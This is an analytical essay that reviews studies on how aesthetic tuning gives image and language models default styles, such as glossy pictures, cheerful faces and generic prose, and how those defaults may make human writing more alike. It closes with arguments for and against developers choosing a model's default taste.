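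The version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore shows a pull instead. Its pictures lost much less polish than the untuned version's, yet the share of requests for which the second picture fitted the request better than the first did not fall significantly (p = 0.57). That measure counts even a small improvement as a success, so the model could keep succeeding while changing its pictures less. Playground's pictures lost as much polish as Stable Diffusion XL's but started out glossier, so much of the difference between the two models is in the default. Playground also succeeded less often, which suggests some pull as well.

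The two reward models may help explain these results. PickScore usually chose the picture that fitted the request, while HPSv2.1 did so only slightly more often than chance. The image model tuned on HPSv2.1 was also the one that largely stopped following such requests. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, but the two image models also differ in their starting point and tuning method.

Much of this evidence depends on Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote the rewritten prompts and judged which pictures fitted them. It might favour pictures that match its own interpretation of a prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with people's and found strong agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.80). A second model, GPT-5-Chat, chose the same picture as Qwen in 85% of pairs, even with its ties counted as choices of the plain picture. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to explain a result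 as large as DanceFlux's.

### Flaws, sad faces and real paintings

Guo and colleagues answer the possible objection that these prompts ask for technical flaws, which a good model should resist. They argue that only a lack of clarity might count as a flaw, that the other traits are matters of style, and that photographers often use blur on purpose.

The reply holds for dim light or clashing colours. But VisionReward's descriptions came from instructions for marking pictures down, and one rewritten prompt asks for rough smudges and objects that look broken. A developer has good reason to train a model to avoid these, and may find it hard to teach a reward model that they are faults unless the user wants them. Still, a model that can't produce a smudged picture on request has a limit, whether or not smudges are artistic, though perhaps few users will mind.

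Facial expressions avoid this difficulty, because a sad face isn't a flaw in an image. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people and edit them to show anger, fear or sadness, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture above the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

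They then wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted each of four emotions in turn, and used BLIP to score how well the face in each picture showed the requested emotion.

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
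| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux did better than FLUX.1-dev on happiness and worse on the other three emotions. A general loss of skill wouldn't produce that pattern, so this is the clearest sign in the study of an aesthetic preference overriding a prompt. But the preference may be a strong default rather than an absolute limit. The failures occurred when the prompt mentioned the emotion in only one place, and a user who described tears and slumped shoulders might get better results.

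Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score human art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while generated pictures designed to look attractive can reach 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for studying personal taste in art, averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 in HPSv3's own August 2025 ranking of image models. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so mismatched captions don't explain the low scores.

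In another test, Guo and colleagues took 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure from AVA, a collection of photography-contest entries, and had an image model make a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the caption described the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. Part of that gap could arise because HPSv3 scores generated pictures higher than photographs, though they report that a large gap remains for pictures from Nano Banana and GPT-Image, OpenAI's image model.

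The scores for the paintings and photographs are evidence of which images HPSv3 scores highly, not of a limit. No user asked for anything, and the other images in the ranking were made for different prompts. A low score for Munch matters to users only if a developer tunes a model on that score and the model then stops painting like Munch when asked.

### Image models that do follow such requests

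Nano Banana's ordinary pictures were about as polished as FLUX.1-dev's, but when asked for less polished ones, its polish score fell by more than nine points, three times as far as FLUX.1-dev's. A model with a glossy default can therefore still be almost completely flexible. Guo and colleagues retried whenever Nano Banana failed to return a picture, so the figures leave out any refusals. Google doesn't publish enough about the model to explain its flexibility.

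FLUX.1 Krea's developers started from an untuned version of FLUX and tuned it to their own taste. The resulting model also moved further than its relatives when given the rewritten captions, and it depicted anger and sadness better than they did, though not fear. A model can therefore have a distinct default style and still depart from it when prompted. Guo and colleagues suggest that the untuned starting point or the lighter tuning may explain Krea's results.

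*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found another exception to a general limit. Sixty social media users rated 1,200 generated pictures and, contrary to the study's hypothesis, judged that pictures of women made from negative prompts matched their prompts best. Negative prompts also led to more sexualised pictures, so a model can follow the words of a request and still add something the user didn't want.

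The bias towards attractive faces also varies between models. When Mannering and colleagues asked for an unattractive face, SDXL-Turbo's pictures averaged 0.49 on their attractiveness scale even before optimisation, compared with 0.15 for PixArt-α. The optimisation therefore can't explain SDXL-Turbo's bias, which may just reflect a lack of skill. When the researchers replaced "a photo of a face" with a detailed caption for each picture, the link between attractiveness and reward generally weakened, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

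### Whether models pick up a conversation's style

People in conversation tend to drift towards each other's sentence length and vocabulary, which linguists call convergence. If a language model does the same, its style shifts from its default towards the user's without the user asking for it.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested this on 16 models, the base and tuned versions of four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The models took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn of existing conversations, which came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues for English learners. Blevins and colleagues compared each reply with the turn before it, and used two baselines: what the original speaker had said, and a random line from the same collection. For length, the measure was

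$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two turns. A reply of 30 words to a message of 10 scores 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1.

Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 cases. In 81% of them, the models matched the previous turn's length significantly better than random lines did, and in 85% they reused more of its vocabulary than random lines did. In 79%, they overdid it, repeating more of the other speaker's words than the original human reply had.

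Tuned models generally converged less than base models, except that they repeated more proper names. This was partly because they had habits of their own, such as the largest tuned Gemma's frequent use of conjunctions. When one speaker pointed out the shelf with the medicine, the base Gemma replied "Thank you", while the tuned one added a question that began with "and". This looks like a mild tendency towards a house style, but tuning sometimes brought the replies closer to human behaviour, because the base models converged more than people do.

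The study provides less evidence about chatbots than its title suggests. The models were playing a character in someone else's conversation, and a 40-token cap left little room for the headings, lists and long explanations that people associate with tuned models. It is still unclear whether a chatbot answers a terse user tersely.

### Imitating an ordinary person's writing

Imitating a particular person's writing is a more demanding test, since the model must replace its default style with someone else's. Famous authors are a poor choice because so much of their work is in the training data. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation of 400 little-known writers of news, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each of six models received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. Separate programs, trained to tell whether two texts share an author,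 then compared the result with what the person had written. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

| Kind of writing | Judged to be by the same author, five samples | Judged to be by the same author, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The models did almost as well on news without seeing the journalist's work, so the high figures there are not evidence of imitation. The models were presumably responding to the topic or to the conventions of news. The blog results are more informative. The samples roughly doubled the success rate, so the models did respond to them, but about four posts in five still failed. Going from two samples to ten made little difference.

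*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each wrote in a very consistent style. Each model saw three of a person's reviews and wrote one about a different kind of product. The study measured the distance between texts using an embedding designed to capture authorship. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A distance below 0.265 counted as a success.

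Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, even when the prompt forbade this, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own texts. GPT 5.2, DeepSeek and Grok averaged distances of 0.45 to 0.49, so their imitations were further from the reviewer they were imitating than another reviewer's work typically was.

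The models also remained recognisable while imitating 100 different people. In 87% of cases, a simple classifier using word counts correctly identified whether a review was written by a human or by one of the six models, and which one. Some of its accuracy may come from typography, because several contractions appear twice in the list of the most useful words, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. A reader might not notice the difference, and neither study asked people whether the imitations were convincing.

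Both studies show a strong pull toward a default, but neither compared models before and after tuning, so they don't show what causes it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training can make language models worse at adjusting to examples in a prompt, which supports the view that tuning is part of the cause. However, this finding also helps the paper's case for the remedy it proposes. Fine-tuning on an author's books got much closer to that author's style than prompting did, so the limit seems to be on what users can achieve by prompting.

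### Which complaints concern a limit

Complaints about the web pages that models generate mostly concern a default. Claude stopped using the typeface Inter as soon as the prompt told it to. Its switch to Space Grotesk doesn't show a limit either, because the prompt didn't say which typeface to use instead. A request for a specific typeface is different and easier to follow.

The glossy look of generated pictures is a default in Nano Banana and a stronger tendency in several open models. It comes close to being a limit only in a model such as DanceFlux, which its developers tuned heavily on a reward that gives the prompt too little weight. The same is true of cheerful faces. Guo and colleagues object that aesthetically tuned models override users' wishes, but their evidence supports this only for particular models, not for aesthetic tuning in general.

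The complaint that a chatbot can't write like the person using it is the one most likely to describe a limit. Most of the current models that Gupta and Ishihara tested couldn't do it, and a more detailed prompt hardly helped. But this is a limit on imitating someone from a few samples, and asking for shorter sentences or no lists is a much smaller request. None of these studies tested such simple instructions, so they can't show whether lists and stock phrases are a default that users could switch off or a habit that would return a few messages later.

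## From a model's default to narrower human writing

Many people never ask a model for a style other than its default. When they put the model's sentences into their emails, essays and stories, that default becomes part of human writing. Writing can then narrow in three places:

- within one writer's work, if a person's letters, reports and stories come to sound alike
- across writers who use the same model, if their texts come to resemble one another's
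- among people who don't use a model, if they pick up its habits from what they read and hear

One person's writing can become more varied while the differences between writers shrink. Someone who has always written short, plain sentences may get more varied prose by accepting a model's suggestions, but also end up writing more like everyone else who accepts them.

### Better stories in a less varied collection

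Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each write a story about the sea. Ana writes about a mutiny, Ben about a disastrous fishing trip and Chloe about a ghost ship, and readers score the stories 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. Then all three ask the same model for an idea, and it gives each of them a map to a sunken treasure. Their new stories score 7, 7 and 8. Anyone who reads only one story gets a better one, but the collection now has one plot instead of three. If readers enjoy a story 2 points less for each time they have already met its plot, someone who reads all three treasure stories gets 7 + 5 + 4 = 16 points of enjoyment, compared with 18 from the originals. Ana still has no reason to return to the mutiny, because her own score would fall from 7 to 5.

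Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this pattern in an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people in the United Kingdom write eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered help. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. The usefulness score included how publishable a story seemed. Writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

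The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from the model and by 0.72 when they could get five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. The model received the same request each time, and writers couldn't change it, so the experiment tested the effect of a default. But the similarity measure used embeddings of whole stories, which probably reflect plot more than style.

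Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which choices that are good for each person leave the group worse off. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, derive a similar result for style from a mathematical model. Writers who conform to a shared norm gain clarity and seem more fluent, but they may conform more than is best for everyone because they ignore how their distinctiveness benefits others.

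### Where the model enters the work

People can use a model to supply ideas, suggest the next phrase or polish a finished draft. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested supplying ideas and polishing, using metaphors by native and non-native speakers. The metaphors as a group lost variety mainly when the model supplied the ideas. When it only refined people's own metaphors, variety stayed close to its original level, and non-native speakers' metaphors remained more varied than native speakers'.

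The choice of model also affects how much human writing narrows. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Padmakumar and He's experiment on argumentative essays as partial support for the claim that models make writing more alike. According to Trott's *Language models and language change*, participants wrote alone, with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model), or with suggestions from InstructGPT (its tuned successor). Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those in the other two groups. This links the narrowing of human writing to tuning more directly than most studies do, although both models are now very old.

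### Polishing a draft

The largest study of polishing, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), used seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026.

| Dataset | Size | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories written in response to prompts | 318,490 stories | Trends and rewriting |
| Patch, a US local news site | 379,583 articles | Trends |
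| Computer science preprints | 80,238 abstracts | Trends and rewriting |
| Speeches in the US Congress | 710 speakers | Clues to age, gender and party |
| Students' stream-of-consciousness essays | 2,348 essays | Clues to personality |
| Responses to news articles | 711 essays by 57 people | Clues to empathy |
| Facebook posts | 107,798 posts by 2,691 people | Clues to moral values |

In the rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five features of its vocabulary and sentence structure, then compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting. Variance measures how much the texts differ from one another, so a fall in variance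 doesn't mean that the prose became simpler.

The paper reports that variance fell by 21% to 50%. Because variance is in squared units, a typical text moved 11% to 29% closer to the average. Of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results, ten showed statistically significant falls, from about 18% to 51%, so the stated range is slightly too narrow. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. Meaning changed little, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to their originals.

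This is experimental evidence that when a model rewrites a collection of texts, their complexity becomes more uniform. The apparent conflict with the metaphor study arises because the two studies measured different things. Polishing can change a writer's sentences without changing the idea.

No people took part in the rewriting, however, and the models rewrote every text in full. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) treats this kind of rewriting as an upper bound on models' effect, since many researchers don't use models and others use them selectively. The paper looked for signs of authors' native languages in research abstracts. Those signs weakened more when a model rewrote every abstract than they did between the years before language models and the years after. Confidence may also affect how much of a model's text people accept. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites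 earlier research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt a model's text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing added their own thinking.

### Trends after ChatGPT's release

The trends that Sourati and colleagues report are correlational. They calculated the variance in complexity for each month, starting in January 2018 and ending in November 2023 for news and November 2024 for the other two sources. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance declined over time in all three. It had already been falling among the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep.

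The news articles also showed a sharp drop at the moment of release. Few local reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks, so this drop may have another cause. The researchers used a detector to estimate the share of texts a model had written each month, and tested whether that share helped predict later variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news.

The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because its test included AI use in each of the previous 20 months, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data. Sourati and colleagues interpret the 20 months as a sign of slow adoption, but the test combines those months and doesn't show which one mattered. Other changes could also have reduced variance. The abstracts come from language processing and computer vision, where many researchers turned to similar topics in these years. Several complexity features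 also depend on length, since longer texts repeat more words, so texts of more uniform length would look more alike.

### Lost clues to the author

The remaining four datasets pair people's writing with information about them, such as their political party or their answers to a personality questionnaire. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then tested them on rewritten versions. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing was lost on the rewritten texts.

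| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The average fall is only about six or seven points, but the classifiers weren't much better than guessing before the rewriting. Afterwards, they more often mislabelled authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

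This part is also experimental, since it compares the same texts before and after rewriting, but it doesn't show that the clues have gone. The classifiers were trained only on unassisted writing, and one trained on rewritten texts might detect clues that these missed. Some clues may also have been indirect. The speeches go back to the 1870s, decades before any woman sat in Congress, so old-fashioned language could help a classifier identify men. A model that modernises the prose would remove that clue without changing any differences between men's and women's writing.

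Sourati and colleagues then checked whether particular words still correlated with traits, and concluded that rewriting erased some links and preserved others. Several of the links they counted as erased had barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and lost statistical significance, while the stronger link between neuroticism and negative emotion words rose from 0.190 to 0.199. Some of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from the significance cut-off.

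### Indian and American writers

A model's default style may be closer to some writers' own style than to others'. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025, reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with GPT-4o completing their sentences.

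On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 when both groups had them. To see which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to the Americans' usual writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12. A larger shift among Indians is plausible, but the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is less certain than the test results indicate.

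Some of the convergence was in subject matter. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Unassisted Indian writers described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while assisted ones wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The emails are a better test of style because they contain few cultural references like these. Classifiers could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when the emails were written without suggestions, and 60% when they were written with them. Unlike Sourati and colleagues, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the assisted texts, so the drop can't be explained by testing a classifier on a kind of prose it wasn't trained on. However, each classifier had only a few dozen emails to learn from.

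Indian writers used a smaller range of words than Americans when writing without suggestions. Suggestions widened the Indian writers' range and removed the difference. Each text became more varied in vocabulary, but the two groups' writing became harder to tell apart.

### Words that people say aloud

It is hard to tell from written text whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because they may have pasted its words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech instead. The current version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words that had followed the same trend in usage before ChatGPT's release.

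In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and for 13 of those the rise was clear. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one.

"Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in the same podcasts. Newer models use it less, and people had begun to mock it as a sign of machine writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers started to avoid it, while words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous", stayed more common.

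They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, people describing new pictures aloud used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change word choice, but not how long the change lasts. Trott mentions some evidence that sentence structures people have recently encountered can influence their own for up to a week.

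Neither part of the study isolates people who don't use a model. Everyone in the experiment had just talked to one, and the podcast data don't identify which speakers had used one. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found words typical of language models becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, but it doesn't isolate non-users either. Comparing podcast guests who have never used a chatbot with those who use one daily would be more informative.

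A word can also spread without making language less varied. Suppose speakers choose "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5%, then shift to 90% and 10%. Variety rises from 0.20 to 0.33 on the Shannon index, which Gude and colleagues used to measure variety in grammar. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT disfavours. They have good evidence that a model influenced speech, but they didn't measure whether speech became less varied.

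### Could models multiply styles?

Trott contrasts the prediction that language will become more uniform with what he calls the nova hypothesis, in which language models cause an explosion of tiny languages, each fitted to one user or one model. People's languages might become so different that they would need models to translate between them. This could happen if a model learned and reinforced each user's style.

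The model of Thejaswi and colleagues helps to show what would have to change. In its simplest version, a writer who keeps using a shared model with a fixed style ends up at

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q$$

where $r_i$ is the style that writer $i$ prefers, $q$ is the model's style, and $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer prefers to keep 60% of sentences short and another 20%, while the model keeps only 10% short. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the writers end up at 35% and 15%, so the gap between them halves from 40 points to 20. It would also halve if the model kept 50% of its sentences short. A better default would improve the style that writers move towards, but it wouldn't stop them from moving closer together. For that, they would need to conform less or use models with different styles. This is a consequence of the assumptions and not a measurement of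 real writers.

Trott proposes looking at whether people use a few standard models or many customised ones, and at how varied machine text is compared with human text. He tentatively expects sameness, because most people seem to use one of a handful of models and make little effort to get unusual language from them. Some evidence from images points the other way. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who adopted text-to-image tools contributed more new ideas than those who didn't, and that the new ideas came from a wider group of people once open-source tools appeared. But these findings concern new ideas in pictures, and a collection of pictures can gain new subjects while its style stays the same.

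The best evidence for multiplication would come from following the same writers before and after they adopt a model, along with similar writers who don't. The adopters' styles should move further apart, while each person's writing stays recognisable from one text to the next. An increase in the average distance between writers wouldn't be enough, because polarisation could also cause it. Trott also raises this possibility, in which some people deliberately avoid sounding like a model, as speakers may have done with "delve". If half of all writers adopted a model's style and the other half did the opposite, the average distance could grow even though only two styles remained.

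## Arguments for and against giving models an aesthetic default

A shared default can make people's work more alike, but a picture has to have some style even when the user doesn't name one. There are three main arguments for having developers supply that style and three against.

Two imaginary users help to test these arguments. One is a design novice who wants a wedding invitation. She gives the model the couple's names, the date and the address of a village hall, but says nothing about style. The other is a painter working on a series about illness, who asks for a portrait with greenish skin, harsh light and a smeared, lopsided face.

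A default covers only what the user leaves open, but it can still affect the painter who wants an ugly portrait, because his request doesn't specify the clothes, the wall behind the sitter or the texture of the paint. If the model fills these in with a soft, tasteful blur, it can weaken the portrait.

### A default is unavoidable

The simplest argument for a default is that no developer can do without one:

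1. Every output has a style.
2. If the user doesn't choose the style, the way the developer built the model determines it.
3. A style determined in that way is a default.
4. So every model has a default, and developers can only decide what it is.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because it assumes the model will produce the same style each time. A developer could instead have the model vary its style between requests. Users still wouldn't have chosen the style, but the model would have no house style.

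Users who see only one result do slightly worse on average when the model varies its style. In the earlier example of 100 users who score three styles, the compromise style averages 6.1 out of 10, while a style picked at random averages about 5.7. But if the model shows one draft in each style and every user takes their favourite, the average rises to 9.7, so variety mostly helps people who are willing to compare drafts.

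Picking a style at random isn't neutral either, since someone has to choose the styles on the list and decide how often each one comes up. If nine of the ten styles come from European and American art, a random choice will usually produce European or American art.

Choosing styles purely at random would serve the novice badly, because her wedding announcement might come out in heavy black lettering on a concrete-grey background. She needs variation among styles that suit a wedding, and deciding which ones do takes some taste. Randomness would do the painter less harm, because an unexpected coat or wall might give him an idea. The argument shows that developers are responsible for the style of whatever users leave open, but not that they should always use one style.

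### Many users only want a competent result

Another argument starts from what users ask for:

1. Many users have no stated wish about style.
2. These users are better off with a competent choice than with a question or a random style.
3. Developers can train a model to make a competent choice.
4. So developers should give models a default.

Premise 2 is flawed because it equates not mentioning style with not caring about it. That is true of some people, but others would know what they like if they saw it and can't describe it, or don't realise they can ask. Lee and colleagues observe that some users describe a scene, while others only hint at a mood or offer a reference picture.

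Whether a question is worth the trouble depends on how much a wrong guess costs. Suppose that answering a question about style takes a user $c$ minutes, fixing a result in the wrong style takes $m$ minutes, and the default suits a share $q$ of users. Going ahead with the default then costs $(1-q)m$ minutes on average, which is less than asking when

$$q > 1 - \frac{c}{m}$$

For a routine email, answering might take half a minute and fixing the result one minute, so the default only has to suit more than half of users. For a wedding invitation, answering might take one minute and fixing the design 20 minutes, so the default has to suit more than 95%. The formula also overstates the case for defaults, because it leaves out people who dislike the result but don't know how to change it.

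What counts as competent is uncertain too. A wedding invitation needs a legible date, room for the address and lettering that will survive a cheap printer. Experienced designers can judge these things, much as Hume's true judges can tell good work from bad, but hundreds of styles meet the requirements, and the choice among them depends on the family. White flowers and thin script may suit one family, while another expects red and gold. Similarly, when Indian writers began to describe a festival, GPT-4o suggested Christmas, which would have been a competent choice for other writers.

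The painter gains nothing from this argument, because he has already said what he wants. It could even harm him if developers equate competence with polish and train the model to tidy up his smears. Guo and colleagues consider the defence that pleasing the majority is practical, but reply that a model can serve people with unusual tastes without making conventional pictures worse, as Nano Banana and GPT-Image already do. So the defence may justify making conventional pictures the default, but not limiting the model to them.

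### A coherent taste is better than an average

An opinionated model is one that its developers deliberately tune to one chosen taste instead of an average of many. The best-known example is FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs and Krea released on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The case for such a model runs as follows:

1. Averaging many people's tastes produces a compromise that few of them love.
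2. Training on one coherent taste produces work that some people love.
3. Work that some people love is better than work that nobody minds.
4. So developers should tune a model to one coherent taste.

Krea's developers imagined one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a model to please either user, but a model tuned on both sets of preferences would satisfy neither. Guo and colleagues report that the team described such compromises as a zone where nobody is happy. Krea's developers applied this only to taste, and thought that large and varied data did help with lettering, anatomy and following the prompt, where there is a right answer.

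Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that the team got better results from fewer than a million carefully chosen images than from larger collections of mixed quality. Public preference datasets had often introduced symmetry, soft textures and bland composition.

Black Forest Labs called FLUX.1 Krea "opinionated" but also promised diverse images and pleasant surprises. It reported that the model matched closed systems such as its own FLUX1.1 pro in tests of human preference. If pooled preferences are a poor guide to taste, a good average rating can't prove that an opinionated model has good taste. The rating may show that one team's taste appeals to other people, but the announcement gives no figures and doesn't identify the raters.

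Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, because its truth depends on what happens to users who prefer a different style. In the example of 100 users, a model tuned to spare prose delights 45 people but averages 5.45, which is worse than the compromise at 6.1. If everyone could choose between two opinionated models, one spare and one ornate, 90 people would get their favourite style, the ten who prefer the middle style would get one they score at 5, and the average would be 9.5. The argument therefore supports having several opinionated models, since a single one that most people used could please them less than the bland compromise it replaced.

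People would also have to choose models for their aesthetic defaults. Readers often pick a magazine partly for its style, but many people pick a chatbot because it is accurate, cheap or already on their phone, and get its aesthetic defaults as a result.

Even a well-chosen opinionated model replaces a crowd's taste with a company's. Krea's next model, Krea 2, shows how hard this is to avoid. In announcing it, Krea (2026) complained that most image models tend to give people something "polished, safe, and nice". Lee and colleagues object to a single polished default and present Krea 2 as a way to explore many styles. But Krea's own staff or contractors made many of the aesthetic decisions. The team chose a small set of highly aesthetic pictures for supervised fine-tuning, to push the model in directions it considered desirable. It collected all its human preference labels in house, from people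 who knew the model's strengths and quirks, and trained the reward model for general appeal on the preference data from that stage.

Lee and colleagues made similar choices for the component that expands short prompts. They gave it extra examples of visually rich and artistic pictures, and a slight bias towards photographic terms when a prompt called for realism. They say they didn't intend to impose a house style, but they still had to decide which pictures counted as artistic.

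In-house raters can apply one standard consistently, and they are less likely than hurried outside raters to be fooled by a model's output. A company that admits to having a taste is also easier to argue with than one that presents its default as what people in general like. However, users have no say in the taste of Krea's staff, and most will never learn how it differs from their own.

FLUX.1 Krea and Krea 2 can be compatible projects, because a model can have a distinctive default and still drop it on request. This flexibility matters far more to the painter than whether he shares Krea's taste. An opinionated model is a risk for the novice, because it might give her a beautiful invitation or one that looks like an album cover. She would do better with drafts from three such models than with one draft from any of them.

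### A default can change its users' taste

The first argument against a default concerns its influence on people:

1. Many people accept a model's default most of the time.
2. Repeated use of a default pulls people's own tastes towards it.
3. People should form their tastes for themselves.
4. So developers shouldn't give models a default.

Guo and colleagues call the effect in premise 2 "reversed alignment", because developers align a model with a collective preference and the model then aligns its users with that preference. Guo and colleagues think the pressure is greatest when a model overrides an explicit request, because presenting a cleaned-up picture as the correct one implies that the user's idea was wrong. They also worry that people will learn from an endless supply of cheerful pictures to treat sadness and fear as inappropriate, though these emotions can warn of danger and help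 people feel for one another.

The evidence for premise 2 is thin. Experiments have shown that a model's suggestions change how people write and that playing a short game with a chatbot changes the words they say. But someone can pick up a word without admiring it, and Guo and colleagues' experiments tested models, not users. To test reversed alignment directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use one of two image models with different defaults and measure their taste in pictures before and after six months of use. If each group's taste moved towards the model it had used, that would be direct evidence for premise 2.

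Guo and colleagues connect the worry to value capture, a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a person with rich and subtle values who enters a social setting that presents simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and who lets those versions take over their practical reasoning. People adopt the simplified versions because they are so clear, both in private thought and when people have to justify themselves to others. Nguyen gives the example of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than opera.

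According to Nguyen, people lose the ongoing process of adjusting their values to their own experience. They buy values "off the rack" instead of tailoring them to themselves and their communities.

Guo and colleagues describe the reward score as a classic case of value capture. Beauty is complicated and disputed, and training replaces the aim of making beautiful pictures with the aim of scoring well. The description fits some developers, but it is less convincing for models and users. An image model has no rich values for the score to displace, and most users never see the score. A team that spends every week trying to raise a number could well come to care more about the number than about the pictures. But Nguyen excludes people who use a simple measure as a rough guide and keep checking it against their richer values. Krea's developers fit that exception when they select pretraining pictures,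 because they use aesthetic scores only to discard the worst pictures. They are more exposed to value capture during reinforcement learning, when they train the model to raise an aesthetic score along with several others.

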